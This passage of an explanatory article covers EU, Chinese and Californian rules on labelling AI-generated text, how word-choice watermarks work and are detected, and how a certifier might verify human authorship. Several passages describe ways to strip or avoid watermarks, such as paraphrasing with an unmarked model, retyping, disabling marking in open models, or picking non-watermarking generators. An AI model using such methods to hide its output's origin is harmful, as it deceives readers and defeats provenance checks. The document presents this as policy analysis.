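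For text, the deployer's duty is much narrower, applying only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines give AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text the duty doesn't cover. A company whose chatbot writes such a novel must put a machine-readable mark in the text, but the person who sells the novel doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it.

Even AI-generated text on public matters needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must at least include checking the facts, so a spell-check doesn't count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines give the example of a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. That book needs a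 label, but a publisher could sell the same text without one after a proper review.

The exception makes sense for a law meant to prevent deception about public affairs, because a reader of a flood warning mainly needs someone to have checked it. But the exception is of little use to a reader who wants a human author, because an unlabelled history book may have been written by a historian, or by a chatbot and then carefully edited by a person.

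### Dates, fines and signatories

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. Under the amended rules, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Steptoe. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and content published before the rules began needs no label, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

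The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply with the European duty to mark AI output. For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, a provider that signs the Code will normally use both a signed record and a watermark, since neither is reliable enough alone. Plain text can't carry a record, so it gets only a watermark. Passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) need no mark because current methods don't work well on them.

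By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed at least one part of the Code, and 103 of them had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney, Suno, ElevenLabs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, but they may still mark their output. The law applies to anyone who offers such a system in the EU, and companies that haven't signed must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

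California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in images, video and audio from large AI services, but not in text, so it does not cover novels. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in its files. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and warn users about content that merely looks AI-generated. China therefore requires platforms to do some of the work that Deezer took on voluntarily, while the European Code only encourages them to preserve marks.

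### A watermark made of word choices

A common way to watermark text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, "listed" and "unlisted", with a new division after every word. The model chooses listed words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Somebody who doesn't know the key will use listed words about half the time, whatever her style. A detector with the key counts the listed words and calculates how unlikely that count would be for a human writer.

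Suppose 70% of the words in a freshly generated text are listed, and editing lowers that share. The table shows how many standard deviations each share lies above the 50% expected by chance. A result above about five is practically conclusive.

| Share of listed words | In a 200-word passage | In a 90,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (unedited) | 5.7 | 120 |
| 55% (heavily edited) | 1.4 | 30 |
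| 51% (almost entirely rewritten) | 0.3 | 6 |
| 50% (no trace left) | 0 | 0 |

The figures are idealized because they assume that each word is an independent draw and that the model is free to choose every word. But they show why length matters so much. Editing that hides the watermark in one passage may leave it obvious across a whole novel, much as Randy Constant's surplus grain became apparent only when someone added up all his sales.

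This kind of watermark has a big advantage over an AI detector, which may wrongly flag a person because of her style. An author's style can't systematically match a secret random list, so the false-positive rate can be calculated from the method and kept extremely low. The main danger for an innocent author is that somebody steals the key or copies a company's marks into her text. The Code calls for companies to test for such attacks.

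The Code doesn't set a maximum error rate, however. It requires companies to demonstrate low error rates and to test whether marks survive paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning, but only as far as technically feasible. Companies may use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. How well their watermarks will work on real novels is therefore still uncertain.

### Does a missing mark mean that a person wrote the book?

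The absence of an AI mark does not reliably show that a text is human-made, because the generator may not have marked its output, the mark may have been lost before anybody checked, or somebody may have retyped or rewritten the text.

Many machine-written texts never had a mark. A novel generated in 2025 can still go on sale without one. If a Norwegian author has AI translate her novel into English, the translation is exempt from marking, even though every English word may come from the machine. Anyone who runs an openly available model on her own computer can switch off its marking software. The Code asks the makers of open models only to warn users against tampering with marks in a file's metadata.

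A cheat can also choose a generator that doesn't watermark its output. Even if 95% of all AI text carried a watermark, the machine-written novels submitted for a human-authorship label would come disproportionately from the other 5%.

Marks can disappear before anyone looks for them. Copying the text removes a signed record, and paraphrasing a watermarked novel with an unmarked model, which costs very little, can remove the watermark. Readers may also be unable to check for marks. Companies that sign the Code must normally offer free detection to the public, but they may restrict their detectors for plain text to verified experts because the results are less reliable. Each company may have a different detector, so finding no mark with six of them does little to rule out a seventh company's model. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

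Retyping a text removes the signed record, but if the watermark consists of word choices, the author also has to change the words to remove it. If she writes new sentences from a chatbot's outline, they carry no watermark, because the chatbot supplied only the plot. Under the Canadian authors' definition, that book would count as human-authored anyway.

Suppose the three conditions each held independently for 80% of machine-written books. Then 0.8³, or 51%, of these books would show a mark. If 5% of all books were machine-written, they would make up 2.5% of unmarked books. A missing mark would be weak evidence that a person wrote the book, and even weaker if the seller had a reason to hide the book's origin.

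### What a certifier can use

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence of AI use than finding none is of human authorship. A certifier could search every submitted manuscript for known watermarks at little cost, because signatories normally have to provide free detection. If this check caught only 30% of false claims and exposure cost $10,000, a cheat would expect to lose $3,000 on every title she submitted. That would deter her if she stood to gain $2,000 by lying, unless she knew to use a model without a watermark.

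A certifier would first need access. The Code's examples of verified experts include researchers, the media and civil society organizations. The Authors Guild could probably qualify. Books by People, as a private company, might have to argue that it has a legitimate need.

Watermarks also work well with recordings of an author's typing. To get past both, a cheat has to reword the text and then type it in, which is a lot of work unless a model that doesn't watermark its output does the rewording.

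The Code could also help after publication. Anyone who checks a text may ask for a signed result containing a hash of the text, the detector's identity and the time. A positive result from the AI company's own detector would give the Authors Guild a much better reason than suspicion to ask for drafts or to sue. The hash would show which text the company had checked.

Such a result, like a detector's score, wouldn't show whether the author or her editor had used the AI. It might not show a breach of the certifier's rules either. Cable reports in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* that in August 2026 Anthropic announced it would watermark more of Claude's output than the Code requires, including some exempt categories. An author's text could therefore carry a watermark even if she had used AI in a way her certifier allows.

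Cable's own article shows how little a mark can reveal. She wrote the first draft by hand, had ChatGPT transcribe photographs of it, and then asked for corrections and criticism. She approved each change and occasionally accepted a sentence the model suggested. A mark would correctly show that AI was involved, but a reader might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had written the article.

### Recording what people did

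McGurk and Khachaturov argue that records should describe people's roles as well as a file's history. A C2PA record can list every edit and every use of AI, they point out, without establishing whether a person contributed what the buyer is paying for. They want records to state who made the final judgments, who is liable and which stages a machine performed, and to distinguish authors from reviewers. For a novel, such a record might look like this:

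| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Plot | The author, with suggestions from a chatbot |
| Sentences | The author, except about 150 that a chatbot rewrote |
| Final decisions on the text | The author |
| Answering for a false statement in this record | The author and her publisher |

Such a record would be more useful than a logo, because readers could apply their own definition of a human book. One reader might not mind the chatbot's suggestions, while another would decide not to buy the book. But the entries could still be false, since a signature on the record proves only who made the statements.

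To check the entries, a certifier would need evidence of how the author worked, and McGurk and Khachaturov worry that collecting it could turn into surveillance. They would keep only the minimum record needed to support a particular claim, and they rule out monitoring workers' emotions. They also want workers to be able to move their records between platforms. Otherwise, a novelist who had written ten books in one company's program might have to keep paying that company to prove she wrote them.

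*Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”* (2026), written by the makers of the signing product RealStamp, makes a more limited proposal. A person would sign her work on her own device, and a public log would record the signature. The makers describe the aim as "Accountability, not purity", and they accept AI-generated work if a person signs it. The signature could help a newspaper reader find out who stands behind a report, but it isn't a claim that a human wrote it. One commenter noted that a signature doesn't prove that no bot was involved, and suggested requiring a physical gesture, such as a fingerprint. The gesture would show that a person approved the signing, but she could approve it just as easily for a novel written by a chatbot.

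McGurk and Khachaturov don't say how small a record can be before it becomes too easy to fake. A signed list of roles protects the author's privacy, but a certifier that sees nothing else relies on her word. Spot-checking the drafts of a few chapters, as described earlier, would be a compromise.
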